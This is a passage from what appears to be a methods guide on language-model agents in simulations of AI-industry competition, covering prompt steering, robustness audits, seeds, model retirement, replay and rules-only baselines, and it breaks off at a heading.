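Personas had a much larger effect than position. Pham and colleagues gave models six personas, from very cautious to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-seeking one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A risk persona thus works as an instruction about how to play, so concluding from such a run that risk-seeking companies cut corners would be circular.

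Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, set out six conditions that a simulation of social behaviour should meet. The name comes from their initials:

- **Profile:** the agents have different backgrounds.
- **Interaction:** they respond to each other's actions, not to summaries supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they keep and update what they have learned.
- **Minimal-Control:** the prompt doesn't tell them to produce the behaviour under study.
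- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** the researcher compares the result with data on real societies as well as with theory.

The Minimal-Control and Unawareness principles concern prompts that lead the actor. A prompt breaks Minimal-Control when it includes the result that the simulation is meant to test. In one study of fake news, the agents' prompt included a statement that people show confirmation bias and the instruction "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". When Zhou and colleagues removed this instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.

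A prompt without any such instruction can still reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Another study gave agents a list of who was friends or enemies with whom, then asked each agent to update its relationships. All six models that Zhou and colleagues tested recognised the well-known theory that friends of friends, and enemies of enemies, become friends. In the repaired version, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. When Zhou and colleagues changed one feature at a time, hiding the purpose made the most difference and interaction alone made little, which suggests that the fall was not mainly caused by having to infer relationships.

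The same faults are easy to introduce into a simulation of AI competition. These invented prompts show one way to repair each.

| Principle | Leading prompt | Repaired prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-Control | You run an AI company. Like most companies in a race, you cut safety work when you fall behind. Set next month's budget. | You run an AI company. Your latest model scores four points below your main rival's. Set next month's budget. |
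| Unawareness | This experiment tests whether disclosure rules make AI races more dangerous. A disclosure rule now applies. Choose Safe or Unsafe. | From this month, every developer must publish its test results. Choose between the full testing programme and the shorter one. |

The first leading prompt would be acceptable for a different question, such as how a market behaves if companies cut safety when they fall behind. The run could then show the consequences of that behaviour, but not what causes it.

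#### How common the problem is

Zhou and colleagues reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers, using six models current in September 2026. On average, the models identified a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65% of cases. The rate was 84% for games and other strategic settings and 62% for markets. The models also judged that 51% of the instructions steered the agents more than necessary.

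The second figure depends heavily on which model judges the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra passed only 28% of them, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also flagged ordinary personality descriptions too often. The review is good evidence that steering is common, but the exact rate is uncertain.

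A model that can name a study's purpose when asked may not think about it while playing. It can happen, though, as Zhou and colleagues found agents citing the friendship theory in their reasoning. They also argue that the problem is growing, because older models recognised only 51% of purposes in a pilot review. But the pilot covered 39 papers, so the choice of papers could explain some of the difference.

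An easy way to check whether an actor could guess the hypothesis is to give its full prompt to several models and ask what a researcher might be trying to find out. If most of them name the hypothesis, the modeller can rewrite the prompt and compare the actor's choices under both versions. Some hints may be impossible to remove, since a prompt that asks an actor to choose a safety budget has to mention safety or use a similar term.

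### The Stanford prompts and the reasons their actors give

The prompts in the Stanford evaluation-market model follow both principles fairly closely. Dave and colleagues address each actor as a strategy team, an investment committee or a regulator's staff, and leave out the simulation's vocabulary. The companies have fictional names. The prompts describe public and secret benchmarks in neutral terms, without suggesting that a developer should try to exploit either.

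This neutrality limits what the simulation can show, because some real companies might deliberately work out what a secret benchmark rewards and train for it. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their result with developers prompted to do so. A second set of runs with such a prompt would legitimately test that scenario if the modeller reported it separately.

They also compared the reasons that three models gave for their monthly plans. The table shows how often an explanation mentioned each subject.

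| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed scores or secret benchmark questions | about 32% | about 32% | about 14% |
| Incidents | about 62% | about 33% | about 21% |

GPT-5.5 mentioned both subjects least, possibly because it wrote shorter explanations. Length is less likely to explain the gap between the two Claude models, because they mentioned secret benchmarks equally often and differed only on incidents. Sonnet's developers may have paid more attention to incidents or had more of them. Counting only the months in which the prompt listed an incident would help show which.

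The comparison uses few runs, only three each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Three runs contain 720 monthly plans, but plans from the same run share a history and aren't independent. The percentages also measure what the models wrote, which can differ from what influenced their decisions. Deleting incidents from saved prompts would test whether incidents affect Sonnet's decisions more than those of the other models.

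### Auditing a claim

Even when a prompt is neutral, choices about how to write it that seem trivial can change the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each copy had a persona describing a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Cooperation fell by 76 percentage points when the persona was written as bullet points instead of a paragraph.

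The same change moved cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A modeller who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter. Other prompt choices had less effect. Describing betrayal in moral terms made GPT-5.2 more cooperative, but changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds made little difference.

Ye and colleagues propose that a stronger claim should need a stronger audit. A study that only suggests hypotheses should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. A study that explains why something happens needs tests of the personas, memory, interaction and environment as well. Advice on policy needs the most. Their Social Simulation Audit Card has five steps:

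1. State the claim.
2. List the choices that could affect it, and separate real differences in the situation from details of the implementation.
3. Decide which changes to test, and what result would count as preserving the claim.
4. Run the tests and report how much the result moved.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions in which it held.

The second step matters most. If a result depends on whether a persona uses bullet points, it is an artefact, because that formatting has no counterpart in a real market. A result that changes with the number of developers may still be correct for small markets, since the number of developers is a real feature of a market.

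Suppose a modeller claims that a disclosure rule lowers the share of Unsafe choices by at least five percentage points. The numbers below are invented.

| Version | Unsafe choices without the rule | Unsafe choices with the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, persona as a paragraph | 60% | 45% | −15 |
| Five developers, persona as bullet points | 30% | 16% | −14 |
| Five developers, reworded instructions | 55% | 42% | −13 |
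| Ten developers | 62% | 61% | −1 |

Bullet points halve the amount of Unsafe play but hardly change the effect of the rule. The modeller therefore can't claim that 60% of choices would be Unsafe without the rule, but the claim about the rule's effect still holds for five developers. It fails for ten, so Ye and colleagues would call it "scope-limited". If the effect had disappeared with bullet points, they would call the claim "implementation-sensitive". Their other two verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive", and "inconclusive" would apply if random differences between runs were too large to tell whether the claim holds.

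Such an audit multiplies the number of model calls a study needs. Suppose the modeller tests the original prompt, two other persona formats, one rewording and one other language model. Running each of these five versions ten times with the rule and ten times without it makes 100 runs, or 24,000 calls at 240 developer decisions per run. Testing every combination of format, wording and model would take 57,600 calls. Varying one choice at a time takes fewer calls but can miss effects that appear only in combination, such as a format that matters only for the second model.

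Both the audit and the PIMMUR principles come from research on simulated people. Ye and colleagues explicitly exclude simulations whose agents represent states and other collective actors, so using their card for AI companies goes beyond their proposal. The tests of format and wording should still apply, because a language model playing a company learns its situation from a prompt, just as one playing a person does.

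### A checklist in order

The checks below go roughly from least to most demanding, and the later ones are hard to interpret if the earlier ones fail. A project can continue after a failed check. For example, if a model can't calculate expected payoffs, the modeller can have the program put them in the prompt and then repeat the test.

| Check | How to do it | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
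| 1. Does the program apply the rules correctly? | Work several rounds by hand and compare | Any claim based on the runs |
| 2. Can the actor follow the situation? | Ask about positions, budgets and recent events at saved points | Claims that it responded to a rival, an accident or its place in the race |
| 3. Can it compare the consequences of its options? | Ask for payoffs that the program can calculate | Claims that it chose a level of risk or made a trade-off |
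| 4. Is the prompt free of instructions to produce the result? | Delete every sentence that describes the expected behaviour and run it again | Claims that the behaviour emerged from competition |
| 5. Is the hypothesis hidden? | Ask several models to guess the purpose, then compare choices under a disguised version | Claims that the actor would behave this way without the hint, if the disguise changes its choices |
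| 6. Does the result survive equivalent wording, labels and formats? | Change one at a time, first at saved points and then in full runs | Any claim about companies that the changes reverse or remove |
| 7. Does it survive a change of language model? | Repeat the main comparison with models from other vendors | Claims about language models in general, leaving only the model tested |
| 8. Does the actor react as people do in the same game? | Compare sequences of moves and responses to rivals as well as averages | Descriptions of its behaviour as human-like |

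## Planning runs that can be repeated

Most checks of an actor compare one set of runs with another. If the same simulation produces a different market every time, a modeller who rewrites a prompt and gets a new result can't tell whether the prompt or chance caused it. The modeller therefore has to find out how much runs differ by chance, and plan enough runs to distinguish the effect of a change from that variation.

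### What it means to repeat a run

"Repeating" a simulation can mean three things. An exact repeat gives the same numbers in every month. A repeat of the distribution gives the same spread of outcomes over many runs, though individual runs may differ. A repeat of the conclusion supports the same claim with a different language model.

| | Rules only | Hosted language model | Open-weight model on the modeller's own computer |
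|---|---|---|---|
| Exact run | Yes, with the same code, software and seed | No, except by replaying saved replies | Possible, if the modeller also fixes the hardware and the way the software groups requests |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes, while the vendor still offers that version | Yes, for as long as someone keeps the model's files |
| Conclusion with another model | Does not apply, but the modeller can try other rules | Yes | Yes |

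Repeating a run exactly helps to find bugs and to confirm that published figures came from the published code. It provides little evidence about competition, because it reproduces the chance events of a single run. A claim about how a market tends to behave requires the distribution of outcomes across many runs with different random draws.

Two random samples from the same distribution can look quite different. Suppose a developer's final market share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across runs. The average of ten runs has a standard error of 20/√10, or 6.3 points, and the averages of two batches of ten will typically differ by about 9 points. If one team finds an average of 58% and a second team finds 50%, chance alone could explain the difference.

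### Why a seed does not fix a hosted model's replies

The seed controls the random draws in the modeller's own program, such as the accidents and the noise in benchmark scores. A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, which make separate random draws to select each word of a reply.

Setting the temperature to zero removes these draws, because the model then always picks the most probable word, but Dave and colleagues warn that replies are still not perfectly repeatable. One cause is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a computer that kept only four digits would calculate 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 1000, because each 0.4 would be lost in rounding. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1001.

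A vendor's server usually processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the software adds numbers, which affects rounding. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. If a developer's model rates "more" and "same" almost equally for its safety budget, a tiny rounding error can switch the answer. The developer then has a different budget, perhaps a different accident record, and a different prompt the next month. A vendor that accepts a seed with each request can fix the random draws, but the seed doesn't control the rounding.

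Setting the temperature to zero also changes how the agents behave. A model that would otherwise play Safe 60% of the time and Unsafe 40% of the time plays Safe every time, so the modeller gains some repeatability but loses behaviour that the simulation may need.

With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the modeller can control most of this. To repeat a run exactly, they need the same files, inference software, hardware and settings. They also need to process requests one at a time or use software whose results don't depend on which requests are processed together. Both options usually make runs slower. The model must also be good enough, and the small Qwen model that Pham and colleagues tested could not reliably follow a race in progress. A larger open model might do much better but would need more expensive hardware.

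### Updates and retirement

The model name in a simulation's code may not always refer to the same model. Vendors often offer both a dated version and an undated name, or alias, that points to whichever version they choose. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks what the alias "gpt-5-mini" will point to after OpenAI shuts down the dated version from August 2025. If a simulation uses the alias, its agents could suddenly run on a different model even though the code hasn't changed. Using the dated name avoids this, but the simulation will stop working when the vendor withdraws that version.

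Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four stages for a model: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. New customers can't use a deprecated model, and requests to a retired one fail. OpenAI also stops accepting requests to a model through its standard interface after the model's shutdown date.

The notice before a model is retired can be shorter than the time it takes to review a paper. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months later, on 30 November. It gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November. In February 2026, it had retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Chen, Benton and colleagues used in their experiment on hints. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in the Prisoner's Dilemma study by Ye and colleagues, is guaranteed only until 15 October 2026.

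The language models used in the Stanford evaluation-market model are also near the end of their guaranteed availability on some services. Google Cloud promises to keep Claude Opus 4.6 until at least 5 February 2027, about four months after the Stanford paper appeared. GitHub (2026) planned to remove Opus 4.6 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 September 2026, and to remove Sonnet 4.6 for most users on the same date. A replication team may therefore find a model on one service after a different service has dropped it, though the two services may not run it with identical software.

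Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts researchers off from ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make past models available again one day. Until it does, nobody outside the company can rerun a study that used a retired model, even to check whether the results have the same distribution. Modellers who might want more runs should do them before the retirement date, because runs with the replacement model would belong to a different sample.

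### How much the Stanford runs differ

Dave and colleagues tested how their developers react to a shock. In month 25, the program raised OpenCore's reasoning, knowledge and coding to 95% of the leader's level. For three months, the prompts included a news story about OpenCore matching the best closed models at roughly a tenth of the training cost.

In the run that Dave and colleagues describe, four of the five closed developers raised the R&D share of their budgets by 3 to 9 percentage points between months 24 and 28. In three more runs, one of them with the same seed, the changes ranged from a cut of 8 points to a rise of 4, and differed in direction between developers and between seeds. The runs therefore don't show that a cheap open rival pushes closed companies to spend more on research. The explanations that the language model wrote for the developers repeated the news story's framing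 in all four runs, even though the news had no reliable effect on the budgets.

The same thing happened when Dave and colleagues ran seven ablations, which are changes made to see what each part of the simulation does. Five each removed one part: the accidents, the regulator, the media, the funders or OpenCore. Another merged all the customers into one group, and the last gave every developer the same starting capabilities. For six of the seven, the effect on market concentration was small or changed direction between seeds, or even between repeated runs of one seed.

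Only removing accidents had a consistent effect. Orion Labs finished with 78% to 82% of the market in the four runs without accidents, compared with 59% to 74% in the matching runs with accidents. The consistent direction is weak evidence by itself, because if seven ablations had random effects, one or two would be expected to shift the result in the same direction at all three seeds by chance. The result is more convincing because the two ranges don't overlap and because accidents also explain much of the difference between ordinary runs.

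#### When the first critical incident comes

Dave and colleagues ran five versions of the evaluator's secrecy policy, each with the same ten seeds, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 each time. Across these 50 runs, Orion's final market share ranged from 7% to 81%, and Orion finished as market leader in 37.

| Orion's first critical incident | Runs | Highest share before the end | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
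| Month 7 (seed 45) | 5 | Below 48% | 7% to 44% |
| Month 20 or later | 8 | 61% to 77% | 32% to 73% |
| Never | 7 | Not given | 39% to 74% |

An early accident hits Orion before it has built up a large share, and Orion never reaches the position it held in the runs where the accident came late. However, the timing of the first critical incident doesn't fully determine Orion's final share. The run with the 81% share fits none of the rows in the table, so Orion must have had a critical incident before month 20 in that run and still finished with its largest share of any run. Final shares within each row also vary by at least 35 points.

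The 50 runs contain only ten accident histories, because runs with the same seed start with the same accidents whatever the secrecy policy. The month 7 row, for example, shows one history under five policies. For a claim about how accidents shape the market, the sample size is therefore closer to ten than to 50, and adding a sixth policy would not increase it. For this reason, Dave and colleagues use these figures only to describe their runs, not to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

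### Matched seeds

Luck on this scale can easily hide the effect of a policy. If Orion has an early accident in the run with secret benchmarks and none in the run with public ones, the difference in its final share is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy. Matched seeds reduce this problem. The modeller runs both policies with seed 42, both with seed 43 and so on, then measures the difference within each pair.

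Suppose the program's random draws give a developer's final share a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The language model's randomness adds variation that the seed doesn't control. The table shows how many pairs the modeller needs to estimate a policy's average effect with a standard error of 3 points, assuming the effect is the same in every pair.

| Standard deviation from the language model | Pairs needed with unmatched seeds | Pairs needed with matched seeds |
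|---|---|---|
| 0 points (rules only) | 50 | 1 |
| 10 points | about 72 | about 22 |
| 20 points | about 139 | about 89 |

In the second row, for example, the variance of the difference without matching is 2 × (15² + 10²) = 650, and 650/3² is about 72. Matching removes the 15² and leaves 2 × 10² = 200, and 200/3² is about 22 pairs. In the last row, matching saves only about a third of the runs because most of the variation comes from the language model.

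Even in a rules-only simulation, one pair of runs is rarely enough, because chance events in the two runs gradually diverge. In the earlier example, Orion's chance of an incident in the first month was 11.6% if it spent 15% of its budget on safety, and 8.3% if it spent 30%. Suppose an incident happens whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that chance, and the program draws 0.10 in both runs. Orion then has an incident in the run with the lower safety budget but not in the other.

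This difference is legitimate, since the safety budget is meant to prevent accidents. But in the run with the accident, the program has to draw an extra random number for its severity. If all events take their numbers from one list, this extra draw uses up the number meant for the next event, and every later event gets a different number from the one it gets in the other run. A modeller can prevent this by using the seed to generate a separate number for each developer, month and type of event, so that an extra accident at Orion doesn't change the random numbers for Apex AI.

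A modeller can easily measure how much variation comes from the language model by running each of ten seeds twice with nothing changed. Squaring the difference in outcome for each pair, averaging the squares and halving that average gives an estimate of the variance that the seed does not control. If this is nearly as large as the variance between seeds, matching will save few runs, so the modeller should plan for more.

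### How many seeds are enough

A simple test is whether an outcome changes in the same direction at every seed. If each seed's direction were a coin flip, the chance that all n seeds agree would be 2 × 0.5ⁿ, since they could all go up or all go down.

| Seeds | Chance that all agree by luck | Expected number of agreements among 13 results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

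The last column matters because a study usually reports several results. For each of the Stanford model's 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction of customers who care about similar skills. With three seeds, we would expect three of the 13 gaps to change consistently by luck alone.

With ten seeds, the main finding passes this test easily. At all ten seeds, the gap grew on the same three benchmarks and shrank on the same ten when every benchmark became secret. Dave and colleagues ran a control in which the scores were reported as if the benchmarks were secret, but the benchmarks rewarded the same skills as before. In the control, each gap grew at 40% to 70% of seeds, about what chance would produce.

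The table shows how market concentration changed when all the benchmarks went from public to secret, calculated from Dave and colleagues' figures for three seeds. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 1 for a monopoly and 0.17 for six equal companies.

| Seed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | −0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
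| 43 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| 44 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.29 |

With all three models, secret benchmarks made the market less concentrated at seed 42 and more concentrated at seed 43. The models may agree at one seed only because they share its random draws, so running several models can't replace running more seeds. Dave and colleagues draw no conclusion about concentration from these runs.

The main finding holds up better when the model changes. On the benchmarks with the largest gaps, the secrecy policies rank in roughly the same order with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 as with Sonnet. However, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each have only three seeds per policy, and all three models operate under the same rules, which may produce this order regardless of the model.

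Requiring every seed to agree would miss some real effects. If a policy raises concentration in 80% of seeds, the chance that ten seeds all agree is only about 11%. The modeller should instead report the share of seeds that went each way. Eight rises in ten runs would give a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 94%, which still includes 50%, the share expected by chance. Forty rises in 50 runs would narrow the interval to between 67% and 89%.

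### Does cost justify stopping at ten?

Dave and colleagues used 50 seeds per policy for the rules-only runs and 10 for the runs with Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the lower number to cost, which they estimate at $1 to $2 per 40-month run. A run takes about 63 minutes on average.

| Seeds for each of five policies | Runs | Cost | Time, one run after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | $50–100 | about 53 hours |
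| 50 | 250 | $250–500 | about 260 hours |

Most research budgets could cover another $200 to $400. The extra time is also manageable because the runs don't depend on one another. With ten running at once, all 250 would finish in about 26 hours if the vendor allows that many requests. The six developers also plan using information from the same past month, so the program could request their decisions simultaneously to shorten each run.

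The estimate of $1 to $2 per run may be too low, since the simulation doesn't record how many tokens (the word fragments that vendors charge for) it uses. Sonnet 4.6 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a developer's prompt has 1,500 tokens and the reply has 400, each plan costs about one cent, and the 240 plans in a run cost about $2.50, excluding the regulator and funders. Even at three times the published estimate, 250 runs would cost no more than $1,500.

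Cost is a better reason for using few seeds during development, when every change to a rule or prompt makes the earlier runs obsolete. Ten seeds, or even three, are sensible for finding out whether a new version works. For the final version of a study, cost doesn't justify stopping at ten if the results include market shares, concentration or the effects of ablations.

Running more seeds with the same model reduces random error, but it can't show whether the result depends on the wording of a prompt or on one vendor's model, so more seeds aren't always the best use of the money. Dave and colleagues report that a run with Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 costs 1.7 to 2 times as much as one with Sonnet. Raising both from three seeds to ten would take 70 more runs and cost roughly $120 to $280. Those runs would probably be the best first purchase for the secrecy finding, which is already consistent at ten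 seeds with Sonnet. For concentration, the modeller needs more seeds with every model.

Each run should count as one observation, however many plans it contains. Ye and colleagues followed this rule in their Prisoner's Dilemma study, which used 30 runs for each version of the prompt. The modeller should also choose the number of seeds in advance, because adding seeds until the result looks clear makes a false finding more likely.

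### What to save

A hosted model may be gone by the time a reader has questions, so the saved files may be the only remaining evidence of what its actors did. They should include:

- the code, the versions of all software, every setting and the seed
- the model's full dated name, the service that ran it, its temperature and other settings, and the time of each call
- every prompt and every reply exactly as sent and received, including invalid replies and fallback actions
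- the full state of the simulation each month, including the ground truth that no actor saw
- the number of tokens and the cost of each call
- for an open-weight model, the model files or a checksum that identifies them, the inference software and the hardware
- a list of every run started, with the reason for discarding any of them

Researchers can easily neglect to keep discarded runs. Dave and colleagues reran any simulation with too many fallbacks. If accidents make invalid replies more common, this could remove some of the most troubled markets from the sample. Readers can check for that only if the discarded runs are still available.

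### Replaying saved replies

With these files, anyone can run the simulation again without calling the language model. The program writes each prompt as before and looks up the saved reply. If the rules and the seed are the same, the market should match the original run in every month.

A successful replay shows that the published results follow from the saved replies and the published code. It also lets a critic correct a mistake in the analysis, or measure customer satisfaction in another way, without paying for new replies. But it can't show that the language model would give the same replies again, and a run counts as only one observation no matter how many times it is replayed.

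Replay also stops being valid once a change to the simulation alters the prompts. Suppose a critic halves the accident rate, and Orion no longer has its accident in month 7. The saved reply for month 8 would still raise the safety budget in response to that accident, and the program would use the reply without reporting an error. To prevent this, the program can compare each new prompt with the saved one and stop at the first difference.

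From that point the modeller can call the language model again, which allows a better test of the OpenCore shock. The program would replay one run up to month 24, then continue it 20 times with the shock and 20 times without. All 40 continuations would start from the same market, so the average difference between the two groups would estimate the shock's effect on that market. Each continuation needs 24 plans to follow the developers to month 28, so the test needs 960 in total, as many as four complete runs. The modeller would have to repeat the test from several other saved markets, because developers might react differently where Orion has already lost its lead.

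## Finding out what the language model adds by replacing it with rules

Suppose a disclosure rule makes an AI race safer in a simulation where language models play the developers. The effect might depend on how the language models make decisions, or the rules of the market might produce it whichever kind of agent makes the decisions. A rules-only run helps separate these explanations because it keeps the same market, scoring and seeds but replaces every language-model planner with written rules.

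The modeller should compare the effect of the disclosure rule under each planner. Rule-based developers might choose Unsafe 70% of the time and language-model developers only 40%, but if disclosure lowers both figures by ten percentage points, its effect is the same under both planners. This comparison takes four sets of runs, with and without the rule under each planner.

### What each outcome allows the modeller to conclude

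The table shows the main possibilities, using invented changes in the share of Unsafe choices.

| Change with rules | Change with language models | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −10 points | −11 points | The effect does not depend on which of these two planners makes the decisions |
| −5 points | −12 points | The direction holds, but its size depends on the planner |
| +6 points | −7 points | The answer depends on how developers make decisions |
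| 0 points | −10 points | The language models may use information that the rules lack, or follow a hint in the prompt |
| −10 points | 0 points | The effect may be built into the planning rules, or the language models may overlook something |

When the two versions agree, the modeller can study the effect with many more random seeds by using rules-only runs, which in the Stanford evaluation-market model cost about a thousandth as much as runs with language models. But agreement doesn't show that either planner behaves like a real company. Both versions also use the same market rules, so a mistake in those rules could make both results wrong in the same way.

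In *EpiWorld* (2026), a language model chooses measures against a simulated epidemic. Replacing it with a fixed rule changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The rule, which chose from the same measures in proportion to the severity of the outbreak, cut the epidemic by 21.4%. The language model cut it by 36.5%, although its measures were almost equally strict on average. The difference therefore seems to come from the timing and placement of the measures. However, the comparison used only one rule, and a rule with better timing might close some of the gap.

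If the language-model and rule-based versions give results in opposite directions, the modeller can't assume that either is correct. The modeller has learned that the result depends on how the actors behave, and has to find out which difference in behaviour changes it.

An effect that appears in only one version is easy to misread when the versions have different numbers of runs. Suppose a policy has a true effect of 5 points under both planners, with a standard deviation of 15 points across matched pairs. The standard error is 2.1 points with 50 pairs and 4.7 points with ten. The effect would probably be clear in 50 rules-only pairs but could easily be missed in ten language-model pairs. The modeller should therefore estimate the difference between the two effects directly, with its own margin of error.

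The rules must also receive the same information as the language model and have the same actions available. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of different information or actions with the effect of the planner. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses a very small replacement to avoid this. It starts with the Schelling model, in which agents from two groups move when too few of their neighbours are like them. A language model judges the similarity of one agent's neighbours, and everything else follows the original rules. In a market simulation, a modeller could replace only the developers' planner and leave the regulator and funders unchanged.

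### The benchmark-secrecy study

The main experiment with the Stanford model is about whether an evaluator should keep its test questions secret. Evaluators often do this because developers can train for a public benchmark, which may raise their scores without giving customers a better product.

Dave and colleagues measure the problem as the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of customers who need similar skills. If a developer scores 0.70 and these customers' satisfaction is 0.65, the gap is 0.05 and the score overstates satisfaction. A negative gap means the score understates it. Secrecy shrinks the gap if it moves it closer to zero, whether the gap is positive or negative.

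The experiment compared five conditions, each with 13 benchmarks. Scores on secret benchmarks come out three months late, and in most conditions these benchmarks also weight the skills differently from their public versions.

| Condition | Benchmarks | Weights on the secret questions |
|---|---|---|
| All public | 13 public | None are secret |
| Mixed | 8 public, 3 partly secret, 2 secret | Different from the public weights |
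| Mostly secret | Mainly secret | Slightly different |
| All secret | 13 secret | More different |
| Control | Reported as if all were secret | The same as the public weights |

The program uses cosine similarity to measure how far the weights differ. The similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are identical. The target is 0.95 in the mostly secret condition and 0.85 in the all-secret one. For comparison, a benchmark that weighted two skills at 0.8 and 0.2 in public and at 0.5 each in secret would have a similarity of 0.86.

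The difference in weights represents several real problems, such as models having seen the public questions in training, or secret questions testing a slightly different mix of skills. Dave and colleagues based the two targets partly on correlations between real benchmarks, but they chose by hand which skills gain weight when a benchmark becomes secret. The study therefore shows what happens if secrecy changes the weights this way, but does not establish whether it does so for any real benchmark.

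In the ten seeds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, going from all public to all secret shrank the average gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. In the 50 rules-only seeds, the average gap shrank on nine and widened on four. The table shows how often each gap widened.

| Benchmark | Seeds in which the gap widened, language model | Seeds in which the gap widened, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Following | 100% | 100% |
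| Clinical Reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Legal Reasoning | 100% | 96% |
| Adversarial Robustness | 0% | 76% |
| Long Context | 0% | 62% |
| The other eight | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Dave and colleagues count 12 agreements in direction out of 13, with Adversarial Robustness as the only exception. Long Context counts as an agreement because its average gap shrank by less than 0.001 under rules, even though the gap widened in most seeds.

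### Why secrecy can widen a gap

Suppose a developer has a capability of 0.50 in knowledge and 0.65 in reasoning. When a benchmark becomes secret, 0.10 of its weight moves from knowledge to reasoning. The score changes by

0.10 × (0.65 − 0.50) = +0.015

The developer's product is the same as before, so its customers are no more satisfied. The gap can grow or shrink, depending on where it started.

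| Gap with public questions | Change in score | Gap with secret questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.035 | Widens |
| −0.020 | +0.015 | −0.005 | Shrinks |
| +0.020 | −0.015 | +0.005 | Shrinks |

In the last row, the weight moves the opposite way, from reasoning to knowledge. This kind of shift is common in the simulation because developers tend to be strongest in the skill a benchmark mainly tests, and the secret version gives that skill less weight.

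Clinical Reasoning is an exception. It gives 65% of its weight to knowledge, but the 13 benchmarks on average give more weight to reasoning (about 26%) than to knowledge (16%). Developers follow the benchmarks and become better at reasoning. The secret version of Clinical Reasoning then moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning, so a test of medical knowledge starts to reward general reasoning.

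The other benchmarks in the suite therefore affect the result. When Dave and colleagues added a benchmark of specialist expertise at the start, the gaps on Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in rules-only runs. The gap on Instruction Following widened in every seed of all nine suites they tried.

The count also depends on which customers the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator looks only at customers with a strong need for safety, four of the 13 results reverse in the rules-only data. The gaps on General Capability, Coding Evaluation and Hard Coding then widen, while the gap on Instruction Following shrinks. So an evaluator can't use "ten out of 13" as a general success rate for secrecy.

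### What the two planners have in common

The language model is told whether each benchmark is public or secret, and it uses this label in its explanations. In month 20 of one all-secret run, it attributed flat scores to the reporting delay in its explanations for three different developers. The rule planner never receives the label but produces nearly the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't require a language model to read the label.

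However, this doesn't show that the language model has no effect of its own. Both versions calculate scores with the same capabilities formula and the same changes in weights, which could make their results agree even if the planners made quite different decisions.

Dave and colleagues tested this in the rules-only runs by splitting the effect of secrecy into two parts. The scoring effect is the change in score when the weights change but the developer stays the same. The capability effect is the change caused by developers building different skills under secrecy. In the invented example below, which has only two skills, reasoning ends 0.006 higher in the secret run.

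| Capabilities used | Weights used (knowledge, reasoning) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public run (0.50, 0.650) | Public (0.65, 0.35) | 0.5525 |
| Secret run (0.50, 0.656) | Public (0.65, 0.35) | 0.5546 |
| Secret run (0.50, 0.656) | Secret (0.55, 0.45) | 0.5702 |

The capability effect is the difference between the first two scores, 0.0021, and the scoring effect is the difference between the last two, 0.0156, which is 88% of the total here. In the actual rules-only runs, the scoring effect made up 96% of the total across all 13 benchmarks, and 93% without the two that test agentic skills. The capability effect was too small to distinguish from zero on 11 benchmarks.

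The agreement between planners is much less surprising if over nine-tenths of the effect comes from a shared formula, because the results would then disagree only if the two planners steered developers in very different directions. The agreement is good evidence that the program's scoring rules drive the main pattern, but we can learn little from it about whether either planner is realistic.

The division covers just the rules-only runs, where the planner doesn't know which benchmarks are secret and so has little reason to change its strategy when they become secret. The capability effect could be larger with language models, as Dave and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the calculation on the final capabilities from the ten pairs of Sonnet runs would show whether it is, without any new calls to a language model.

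#### Where the planners may really differ

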